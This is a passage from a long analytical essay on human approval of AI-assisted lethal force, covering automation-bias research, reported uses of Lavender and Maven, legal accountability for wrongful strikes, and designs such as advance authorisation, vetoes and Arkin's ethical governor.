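Motivation also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real jobs. The survey suggests that many participants accepted bad advice because they had no incentive to review it properly. An officer approving strikes knows that lives are at stake,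 but may also be under pressure from superiors to finish quickly.

### When no picture shows the answer

All of these tasks had a correct answer, which a judgement of proportionality often lacks. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied something closer to that judgement with 62 US military cadets. The cadets worked in a command simulation for three months, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians to the reverse.

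After each cadet made a first choice, the adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians even though more soldiers would die, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen ended with their original choice.

Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect. After the first advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their minds, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a person. A staff officer who recommends a strike could therefore sway a commander as much as software does.

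The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they reconsidered on their own or because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Changing one's mind after hearing an argument is not a fault, but the cadets learned no new facts between their choices. If an officer's view of excessive harm can change that easily, whoever writes the recommendation has a large influence on the decision, even when the officer has plenty of time.

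### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known report of hurried approval in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told him they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. They also said the army had decided in advance to allow up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

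The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, also think the account of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders would accept.

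The number of seconds matters less than the dispute over it implies. If officers checked only that the target was a man, they would have approved every male civilian the system had marked by mistake, even if they had spent an hour on each check. If commanders had instead decided to accept doubtful identifications, even a conscientious analyst following the rules would have approved them. A preset allowance for civilian deaths would also have settled much of the proportionality question before anyone looked at a particular house.

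### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign in Iran raised the same worry on a larger scale. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February 2026. One person approving 1,000 strikes in turn over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people working in parallel would have about 14 minutes per strike, but keeping ten on duty around the clock would take thirty people working eight-hour shifts.

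These rates of work do not show how long anyone spent on a target. Staff can prepare target files long before a war, though a file can go out of date before anyone uses it.

Maven also reduces the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which an American corps using it needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Much of the work saved was presumably clerical, but a smaller staff is also less likely to include someone who happens to know that a building has changed hands.

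An American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

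Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Any of the reported causes could have led to the strike even with a human making the decision. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer could have studied the file for the full 14 minutes and still approved the attack. If someone gave a warning that others ignored, the person who could have stopped the strike either did not receive it or was not persuaded by it.

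Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI. The arithmetic supports their concern about speed. But the reports on Minab point at least as much to bad information as to haste, and until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can say how much the software contributed.

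### What more seconds would cure

An approver can fail because there is too little time to look, because the evidence on the screen is wrong or incomplete, or because the institution rewards agreement. Allowing more time directly addresses only the first of these problems.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed strikes, 100 are mistakes. A careful reviewer could spot 60 of the mistakes in the pictures provided, such as a school bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. The other 40 do not show in the pictures, perhaps because a family has moved into an old barracks since a satellite photographed it.

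| Conditions of review | Mistakes stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds per strike | 20 |
| 60 seconds per strike | 50 |
| One hour per strike, same pictures | 60 |
| 60 seconds per strike, with new pictures that expose 30 of the hidden mistakes | 80 |
| 60 seconds per strike, same pictures, but reviewers reject only half of the mistakes they notice | 25 |

Lengthening each review from 10 seconds to 60 stops 30 more mistaken strikes and raises the total reviewing time from under 3 hours to almost 17. The extra time is worthwhile if the targets can wait. Lengthening each review from a minute to an hour stops only 10 more, because reviewers have little left to find in the same pictures, and raises the total to 1,000 hours. The table leaves out correct strikes that reviewers would wrongly reject, and those rejections can also lead to deaths.

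Time can help with poor information if someone uses it to get better information. Fourteen minutes may be enough to redirect a drone or phone an analyst who knows the district. The crew of a ship under missile attack can seldom do either, so better information has to be on the display before the attack begins.

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, argues that systems which turn raw data into finished target profiles deprive the approver of the context needed for a legal judgement. A person who sees the original photographs and reports can work out who is a lawful target, but one who sees only a recommendation can do little more than endorse it. Villar reasons from how such systems work and offers no measurements, and the argument goes too far if the approver can open the underlying reports. A useful test of any system is therefore how many of the reports behind a recommendation an approver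 can read before the deadline.

Institutional pressure may be the hardest cause to detect, because a reviewer who approves a target to protect their career leaves the same record as one who was convinced. Research on blame suggests that people usually condemn harmful action more than equally harmful inaction, which ought to make approvers hesitate. But a headquarters can reverse that incentive by counting approved targets as output and asking for an explanation only when somebody rejects one. It can also write deference to an algorithm into its procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if orders require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not with operator bias. A reviewer under such pressure might still approve the target if given another minute.

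### Remedies for uncritical approval

Having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's does not by itself stop them from deferring to it. Participants in the robot experiments answered first, and most changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first, and some still switched to wrong answers.

A commander can use the record of where reviewers and software disagreed. Suppose they disagree about 100 of 1,000 targets. Having a second reviewer spend ten minutes on each of those 100 would take about 17 hours of work, compared with about 167 hours for all 1,000. If the second reviewer saw the evidence but neither of the first two opinions, agreement with one of them would be stronger evidence that it was right. The method would still miss mistakes shared by the first reviewer and the software, which are likely when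 both rely on the same old photograph.

Designers can also use *cognitive forcing functions*, which make advice harder to accept without thinking, for example by imposing a pause before it appears or by showing it only when the user asks. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which these measures reduced overtrust in AI advice about planning healthy meals, and suggest trying them for life-or-death choices. They may suit a planned strike, but a compulsory pause would use up the seconds an operator needs to respond to a rocket.

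Showing operators how well a system has performed in testing is an easier remedy. The West Point cadets adjusted to that information, though it was only one sentence about the adviser's training. A useful display would have to be more specific, since software that recognises tanks well in a desert may do badly in a town. Explanations of the machine's reasoning are a less reliable remedy. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs which make users verify the output independently work better.

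Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing considerations together when a choice has no correct answer. An officer deciding on a strike would then see the expected military gain and civilian harm on the same screen, with the case for and against the strike, before hearing any recommendation. The cadets in their study received the two sides one after the other, and nearly all of those who changed their choice after the first recommendation changed it again after the second. The researchers did not test whether seeing both sides at once produces steadier judgements, though such a test would be easy to run.

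Improving the machine will not remove the need for these measures. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people missed more errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped expecting mistakes. Similarly, airport baggage screeners may go months without seeing a real weapon, so some X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons to keep them alert. An army could plant false targets in its exercises and count how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers approved 19 out of 20, their commander would have good reason to change how they work before relying on them in a war.

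## Who answers for a wrong judgement

Even the best-trained reviewers will approve some mistaken strikes. When a mistake kills people unlawfully, their families and the courts will want somebody to answer for it. Many people support human approval mainly for this reason, since nobody can put a machine on trial.

### Three meanings of accountability

"Accountability" for a strike can mean explanation, liability or traceability. Someone can *explain* a strike if they can give the reasons for it and answer questions about them. Someone is *liable* for it if the law can punish or discipline them or make them pay. A strike is *traceable* if investigators can find out which people and machines contributed to it.

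Knowing who approved a strike often doesn't explain why the target was chosen or lead to anyone being punished. A log may show which lieutenant pressed the button, but the lieutenant may have no idea why the software picked that house. A government can also pay compensation without anyone being punished. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The US Navy court-martialled nobody, although it was publicly known which captain had decided to fire.

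### The argument for an approver

The argument for human approval has three premises:

- Someone must answer for an unlawful death.
- Only a person can answer for it.
- Human approval identifies that person.

Someone must answer for an unlawful death. In war, a strike that kills civilians can be lawful, but somebody should still be able to explain it, even if nobody is liable for it.

Boulanin and Bo (2023) report in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* that states agree machines cannot be held accountable for violations of humanitarian law. Only individuals can commit war crimes under international criminal law, as the Graduate Institute in Geneva notes. But governments, police forces and companies can also answer for a wrong judgement by paying compensation, explaining what went wrong and changing how they work.

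The weakest premise is that approval identifies the person who should answer, because the person who approved a strike may not have caused the mistake. Investigators can also identify people when nobody approved the particular strike, for instance by finding out who switched the weapon on. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the user of an autonomous weapon always commits the physical act of an unlawful attack, even when the system fails and hits something the user did not intend.

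If that is right, the problem is what the user knew. Machines that learn from their surroundings will make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the *responsibility gap* in 2004.

### When a disproportionate attack is a crime

An attack can be unlawful without anyone having committed a crime. A court decides whether an attack broke the proportionality rule by asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen. It can convict someone of a war crime only if it also finds the *mental element*, which concerns what the accused actually knew and intended.

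The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022) compares the two main treaties on disproportionate attacks. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I applies only if the attacker acts "wilfully" and "in the knowledge that such attack will cause excessive loss of civilian life" or other excessive civilian harm, and the attack kills or injures someone. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, covers an attack even if it turns out to harm nobody, but the attacker must launch it intentionally, knowing that it will cause harm "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. The court's Elements of Crimes, which spells out what prosecutors must prove, adds that the accused must personally have made that value judgement.

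Human approval may not secure accountability, because the less carefully approvers examine an attack, the harder it becomes to prove that they committed a crime. An officer who glances at a screen and accepts the software's recommendation may never have formed a view on whether the harm would be excessive. It would be easier to convict an officer who studied the pictures, saw families in them and approved the attack anyway.

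*Recklessness* means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In its commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, and international tribunals have agreed, at least for attacks on civilians. Many scholars think the Rome Statute generally excludes recklessness. According to SIPRI, someone who used an autonomous weapon despite foreseeing that it might strike indiscriminately might therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not the Statute. For disproportionate attacks, even the Protocol seems to leave less room for recklessness, because it uses the words "in the knowledge".

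Carelessness is not enough for a war crime under either treaty. Failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but prosecutors can use it as evidence of intent. Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others leave carelessness to military discipline. Even negligence may be hard to prove if automation bias or a confusing display kept the user from noticing the risk.

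The person who sets the policy often knows more about its likely results than those who carry it out. If software is wrong about one target in ten and its mistakes are independent, an officer who approves one target can truthfully say that the target was probably correct, but a commander who orders strikes on 44 such targets can be 99 per cent sure that at least one is a mistake. That knowledge does not make the commander a war criminal, since planners of almost any long campaign know that some strikes will go wrong, and a prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander knew about a particular attack. But it gives investigators good reason to ask early who accepted the error rate.

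### Commanders and their subordinates

Commanders who order a crime are liable for it. *Command responsibility* covers those who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if they "should have known" about the crimes, a rare case where negligence can be enough for guilt.

Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the machine struck the wrong target and the operator had no guilty knowledge, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Some scholars would treat the machine as the subordinate. A court would then have to find that a weapon had criminal intent, and nobody could sensibly punish the weapon. States at the Geneva talks have agreed not to treat such weapons as human, which seems right.

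Command responsibility is most useful when someone knowingly misuses the machine, for instance if operators approve targets they know are civilians and their commander ignores complaints. Even then, lawyers disagree about how much a commander must find out. Some scholars cited by SIPRI would consider a commander negligent for failing to install a software update that the commander knew would make a weapon more accurate.

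### When the state is responsible

A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, even if no individual is guilty. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that this responsibility covers wrongful acts involving artificial intelligence.

Gaeta has no doubt that a state must answer for what its armed forces' autonomous weapons do, including strikes the user did not intend. Pacholska, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute, accepts that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but finds that it poses no unique problem for state responsibility. McFarland (2020), in *Accountability*, rejects the idea that autonomy creates any accountability gap.

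The arguments for attributing the act to the state are persuasive, but the state is responsible only if the act also breached international law. The proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker should have expected, so a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen may not violate it. Lawyers also disagree about whether hitting civilians by mistake violates the ban on making them the object of attack. It may be easier to show that the state failed earlier to check the target, train the operators or review the weapon's legality. If a state buys a weapon from a private company without a proper legal review, it is responsible for that failure even if it is not responsible for what the company's engineers did.

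A state that is legally responsible must make full reparation, but usually only another state, not the victims' families, can bring the claim. National courts may also be unable to hear the families' claims. American law, for example, bars claims against the government arising from the armed forces' combat activities in wartime.

The government that carried out a strike normally investigates it. SIPRI found no universal guidelines for such investigations, and states need not share details of how they conduct them. Some armed forces assess every strike afterwards, and these assessments can lead to compensation or prosecution. Victims' families may receive compensation without learning why the strike happened.

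### Deaths caused by police

Human rights law requires the state to investigate when its agents kill someone, as the European Court of Human Rights held in the Gibraltar case. The investigation must be independent and able to lead to the identification and punishment of those responsible. This duty should also apply if a police robot fires the shot, whether or not an officer approved it. Investigators would have to examine the robot's software and instructions as well as question any officer involved.

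In English criminal law, someone who uses force that would be reasonable in the situation they honestly believe they face is not guilty, even if the belief is mistaken and unreasonable. In a civil claim for damages, a mistaken belief supports a defence only if it is also reasonable. An officer can therefore be acquitted over a shooting that still leads to an award of compensation.

In July 2005 London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. Prosecutors charged no officer, but in 2007 a jury convicted the force under health and safety law, and the judge fined it £175,000. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that the decision not to prosecute any individual did not breach the right to life. The case shows that an organisation can answer for a series of mistakes, although the victim's family had wanted individual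 officers prosecuted.

An officer who approved a robot's shot because the software had marked a phone as a gun could rely on the same defence, since the mistaken belief would be honest. In a civil case, the court could ask whether it was reasonable to trust software with that record of mistakes, and the answer might depend on test results the officer had never seen.

### Blame without control

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that requiring a person to approve or supervise an automated system's actions can move blame onto someone who had little control over them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

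Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. The plant's operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level. The Air France pilots put the aircraft into a stall after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus had begun replacing sensors of that type but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Early news reports of both accidents focused on human error.

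Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits and press reports blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and because the technicians could not see the fault. A strike that kills civilians is likely to make the news long before anybody has examined the software.

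A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the company had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver behind the wheel looked down shortly before the crash. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault for looking away, but the people who disabled the automatic braking also contributed to the death.

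Elish also says operators tend to become "liability sponges", who take on responsibility when it is unclear who else should bear it. The argument is about public blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, has analysed Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Fink cautions against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. Fink also points out that officials can be formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence, which sets them up for failure.

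The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, but the same thing could happen in an army. Fink judges oversight by the person's authority, their understanding of the system and the conditions they work in, which are all sensible to check before blaming an approver. An officer has little real authority to refuse a target if their commander reprimands anyone who rejects more than a few.

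### Holding other people responsible

Defenders of human approval can reply that blaming the approver need not excuse anyone else. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that EU law divides responsibility for oversight: the provider must design a system that people can oversee, and the organisation using it must assign competent people to oversee it. Courts and armies could similarly hold others responsible, such as the commander who set a time limit, the designers of the display, or the official who accepted a known error rate.

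These people cannot plausibly claim that poor checking surprised them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment with 40 clinicians in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with an AI's help. An organisation that relies on hurried approval as its main safeguard should expect it to fail fairly often.

Designers are still hard to prosecute for war crimes. They usually work in peacetime, often spread across several companies, and may not know where an army will use the weapon. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is liable only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, which few engineers do. Gaeta suggests that the duty to review new weapons could also bind the individuals who develop or acquire them, so that a serious breach might be a crime, but says the idea still needs testing.

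Suing the manufacturer may be easier in some places. Bauer explains that a new EU directive on defective products lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive may be of little help to a family bombed in another country. In the United States, military contractors can often escape liability if they followed the government's specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about.

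Blaming a commander or a designer depends on evidence about decisions made well before the strike. To blame a commander for the time limit, investigators need the order that set it and proof that the commander knew how often the software was wrong. To blame a designer, they need the version of the software that was running, its test results and any settings the army changed afterwards. They also need to see what was on the approver's screen and for how long. The records proposed in the US Senate would supply some of this evidence, but if a log contained only the target and the approver's name, investigators would focus on the approver.

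### One strike, three kinds of approval

Suppose an army uses software to find rocket launchers. The software mistakes a water tanker in a town for a launcher, and a missile kills nine people queuing beside it. A drone had been filming the queue for several minutes, and a person watching the video could have stopped the strike in time. The commander had read test results showing that the software mislabels one in ten vehicles in towns, but the operators had not.

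In each version, the state has probably broken the law by failing to do everything feasible to check the target. The victims' government could claim reparation, and the families could try to sue the army or the manufacturer. The position of the individuals differs between versions.

| Version | Prosecution | Discipline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves in 20 seconds | Unlikely for the officer, difficult for the commander | The officer if they ignored the video, the commander for the time limit | The officer chose the target without guilty knowledge |
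| An operator could veto but does not | Uncertain even if the operator saw the queue | The operator if they were inattentive, the commander for overloading them | The law on failing to act is unsettled |
| A commander authorises the strike in advance | Possible for the commander, but difficult | The commander, for including the town | Nobody is guilty if the commander did not foresee the danger |

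The officer in the first version saw a still picture and the label "launcher". The commander's twenty-second limit left no time to open the video. The officer believed the target was military and expected no civilian deaths, so a war crimes charge would probably fail. Disciplining the officer for obeying the time limit would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone. If the officer had opened the video, seen the queue and approved anyway, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case.

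In the second version, the weapon gives notice that it will fire in 20 seconds unless the operator stops it. The operator is watching four screens and does nothing. Nobody can tell from the log whether the operator agreed with the strike or was looking at another screen. Even if the operator saw the queue and let the missile launch, it is unclear whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so, and some national laws cover such failures. But the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about them.

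In the third version, the commander spent the previous afternoon choosing the area and the hours in which the weapon could strike launchers, and included the town despite having read the tests. On Gaeta's account, activating the weapon makes the strike the commander's own act. The commander also had time to think and can be asked to explain the choice. A prosecutor would still have to prove more than carelessness, but would have better evidence of what this commander knew than of what the hurried officer or the silent operator knew.

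A criminal case against a commander would be weaker if the commander had never opened the weapon's test report, which gives commanders some reason not to read such reports. An army can counter this by requiring commanders to sign for the test results before they activate the weapon. A commander who signed could not easily claim ignorance, and the army could discipline one who activated the weapon without signing.

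## Judging in advance, keeping a veto, or reviewing afterwards

A commander can learn from a weapon's test report how often it makes mistakes, but not whether its future strikes will be lawful, so somebody still has to judge that. If there is no time to pause before each shot, a commander can authorise a class of strikes beforehand, or a supervisor can watch and stop any that look wrong. Programmers can also write the legal test into the software, and a court or senior officer can review the action afterwards. All of these save time when force is used, but they change what the person judges.

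### Assessing every possible strike

The ICRC says the user must assess every possible strike at activation, allowing for any change they could reasonably foresee. The user can do this without picturing each strike separately, because if the worst strike that could reasonably happen would be lawful, the others would be too. The limits that the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons make this assessment manageable by removing the worst cases.

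The limit on target types excludes objects whose legal status changes quickly, such as borrowed trucks. The ICRC considers an enemy submarine a better target for an automated weapon, partly because a merchant ship is unlikely to match the submarine's sonar signature.

The facts are less likely to change during a search if the area is smaller and the search is shorter. Capping the number of strikes limits the damage if the user has misjudged, though it does not make any strike lawful. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent. Its ban does not cover a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can deactivate itself.

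Keeping civilians away does the most to simplify proportionality, and armed forces sometimes arrange this themselves by putting up barriers around the area.

The user also has to understand the weapon, including how its sensors perform at night or in bad weather and how the enemy might fool them. The ICRC compares using an unpredictable weapon to firing blind, and thinks that weapons that keep learning after activation are probably indiscriminate by nature. This is persuasive for software that changes during an attack, but less so for software that stopped learning before the tests, because the army can then test the version it will use.

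Advance approval covers only the use that reviewers assessed. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) warn that a system's function can drift after its legal review. They give the example of Maven, a video analysis tool that operators later adapted for targeting.

### Radars at sea and trucks in a town

Two invented cases show how much the limits matter. In the first, a patrol aircraft finds two enemy warships in a square of open sea 20 kilometres across. The commander activates a munition that will search the square for one hour and strike at most twice. It dives only onto a type of air-defence radar that merchant ships do not carry.

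The warships will remain military objectives for the whole hour unless they surrender, so the main danger is that a civilian vessel sails into the square. A merchant ship at 20 knots covers 37 kilometres in an hour. If the aircraft has found no civilian vessel in the square or within 37 kilometres of it, none at that speed can arrive within the hour. The aircraft has to search about 7,700 square kilometres, which is practical with a good radar.

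The worst strike the commander can reasonably foresee is therefore one on a warship with no civilians nearby. The commander can judge that strike before activation, though someone should be able to call off the munition if a ship surrenders. Lawyers may dispute whether anyone has properly verified the particular radar the munition hits, but the danger to civilians is small.

In the second case, a weapon searches a town for 24 hours for a model of truck that the enemy has borrowed to carry soldiers. The town has 400 such trucks, and 10 of them are carrying soldiers. Suppose the software correctly accepts 90 per cent of those 10 as targets and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the other 390. It would accept 9 military trucks and about 20 civilian ones, so roughly two-thirds of the trucks it accepted would be unlawful targets.

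Better target recognition would not make activation lawful. A truck that carries soldiers at noon may carry children at three o'clock. Even if the software always noticed the difference, a truck full of soldiers could be passing a school when the weapon struck. At activation, the commander does not know which truck the weapon will hit, where it will be or who will be beside it. The worst strike that could reasonably happen is plainly unlawful, so the commander must not activate the weapon.

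The commander could limit the search to ten minutes on one stretch of road that soldiers have closed to civilians. That would make the strikes much easier to assess, but the commander would have nearly chosen the target and might as well approve the strike itself. The ICRC would still object, because a borrowed truck is not military by nature. The ICRC's rule is stricter than necessary for a road that only the army can use, but it is simpler to follow and harder to abuse.

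Lengthening the search makes the first case much harder. In 24 hours a ship at 20 knots covers 889 kilometres, so the aircraft would have to check about 2.6 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the Mediterranean. The commander could instead renew a one-hour authorisation after each new search, which takes more work but keeps each judgement possible.

In policing, advance authorisation suits action against equipment better than lethal force. A police chief could authorise officers to jam any drone that enters the closed airspace over a stadium during a match. But human rights law requires an imminent threat to life before police shoot someone, and nobody can decide the day before that a particular spectator will pose one.

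### When a veto is real

A supervisor can use a veto only if there is time to review the action before it happens. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for automating computer security, divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs for the review. If the result is less than one, the person cannot finish the review in time.

If a proper review takes 15 seconds, the ratio of available time to review time is at most 0.27 for a fast anti-ship missile that crosses a gun's range in two to four seconds. An operator with a veto over that shot could not properly review it in time. For a slow drone that takes 23 seconds, the ratio is about 1.5, but it falls below one if two drones arrive together and need separate reviews.

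The order to stop also has to arrive in time. Suppose a missile flies for 60 seconds towards a lorry, sending back video, and nobody can divert it in the last 10. If the signals take half a second, the supervisor has about 49 seconds. If each review takes 15 seconds, the supervisor can review three missiles launched together, but not four. The supervisor also needs to see the target and have the authority to stop the strike alone, because a superior officer may not respond in time.

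When the supervisor is too busy to review a strike, an approval requirement stops it, while a veto lets it go ahead. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are mistakes. The supervisor reviews 700 of them in time, including 35 of the mistakes, and spots 21 of those. If each strike needs approval, the system carries out 14 mistaken strikes and 665 correct ones. If the supervisor has only a veto, it carries out 29 mistaken strikes and 950 correct ones.

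The choice depends on the targets of the 285 lost strikes. If the strikes would have intercepted rockets heading for a town, more people could die without them than from the 15 additional mistakes. If the targets were parked lorries, the army can usually strike them later.

Designers can strengthen a veto by making the weapon circle for a minute before it attacks, or by preventing it from starting new attacks unless the supervisor has recently confirmed that they are at the controls.

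A supervisor who cannot stop one shot may still be able to prevent later ones by switching off the automatic mode. This is real control over the weapon, but it should not count as a review of each shot.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a veto is real. Bauer makes this point about the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing high-risk civilian systems be able to override them. An inspector can check that an organisation appointed and trained somebody, but has more difficulty checking whether that person could have overturned the result. Armies could measure this ability directly by sending a friendly drone into a mock raid and timing how long the supervisor takes to stop the gun.

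An armed police robot that fires unless somebody objects would be a bad use of a veto. It would make lethal force the default, even though the law treats it as a last resort and a robot can usually wait for an officer to approve.

### Letting software apply the test

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in the late 2000s. This program sits between the software that selects the robot's actions and the robot's weapons. Before each shot, it checks for prohibitions, which programmers derive from the laws of war, and for obligations, which come from the robot's orders. It permits the shot only if no prohibition applies and an order requires it, so the robot holds fire in situations the rules do not cover.

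The governor then searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little civilian harm as possible. It blocks the shot if the harm would still exceed the level allowed for a target of that military importance.

In the earlier example of the rocket launcher beside a flat, a large bomb would kill an expected one civilian and a smaller bomb an expected 0.2. If the permitted level is 0.5, Arkin's governor rejects the large bomb and allows the small one. A computer can make this comparison faster than a staff officer, and may evaluate options the officer would miss. The governor can also estimate the harm, which is largely a matter of measurement and probability. But deciding whether the harm is excessive means judging how many civilian lives the target is worth. Somebody else has to make that judgement and set the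 limit that the governor enforces.

In 2013 the legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher suggested a way to reduce the difficulty. Armed forces could set cautious limits on civilian harm for each kind of target and adjust them as the fighting changed. The machine would not have to find the exact point at which harm becomes excessive. If every reasonable commander would accept an expected 0.5 civilian deaths to destroy a working launcher, a strike below that limit is proportionate even though the machine has not weighed the harm against the military advantage. Because the limits are cautious, the army would forgo some lawful strikes.

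The limit is reliable only if the facts behind it are correct. If the crew has abandoned the launcher and it no longer works, destroying it may bring almost no advantage, and even 0.2 expected deaths could be excessive. If the sensors miss half of the people in the building, the true number of expected deaths is twice the estimate. The army also needs to track the total, since 40 strikes at the limit would kill an expected 20 civilians.

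A person who sets such a numerical limit is authorising strikes in advance. This keeps some human judgement, but the person judges a typical launcher rather than the one beside this flat.

Critics object that software recommending whether an attack is proportionate displaces the reasoning the law expects of a commander. A learning system compares a new case with patterns in its training data, which can include correlations that are irrelevant to the decision. A commander is supposed to judge the particular case, drawing on military experience, what other responsible officers would accept, and an understanding of what it means to kill someone. On this view, even a commander who makes the final decision may end up reviewing the software's answer instead of working out their own.

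The objection is strong against software that displays "proportionate: 87 per cent", because nobody can say what the figure measures. It is weaker against software that counts the people in a building. A count that leaves someone out can still distort the commander's reasoning, but a tired analyst can make the same mistake, and investigators can later check the count against who was there.

Assaad and Dorsey write that designers rarely build safeguards for proportionality and harm estimation into these systems, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. The claim about technical possibility seems right for judging whether harm is excessive, but it goes too far for estimating harm, since armed forces already use computer models of blast and population, however imperfect.

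Police could not use the military version of the test. Their software would have to count harm to the suspect, predict what the suspect was about to do and establish that no warning, retreat or lesser weapon would work, none of which can be done with a casualty limit.

### A simulated assessment

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models a proportionality assessment that a person and an AI system make together. In its hypothetical operation, an army uses a software flaw to shut down a coastal city's air-defence network for 60 minutes so that its aircraft can get through. The cyberattack could also cut a hospital's data links and disrupt the control of shipping.

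The model tracks six quantities, including the person's trust in the AI, their shared awareness of the situation, and the authority the person delegates. Authority changes at a rate of 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty. At the starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, this comes to 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI at first gains authority. Trust later collapses and the AI loses that authority. The proportionality score was positive for only 44 per cent of the mission, which the researchers treated as a reason to delay, abort or replan the attack.

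No people took part in the simulation, and the researchers chose the starting values. A bigger problem is that the model calculates military advantage partly from the AI's authority. The calculated advantage of silencing the air defences therefore falls when the person trusts the software less, although the aircraft would benefit just as much. Nothing in the legal test supports this. The 44 per cent comes from the equations and is not evidence of how well a real team would judge an attack.

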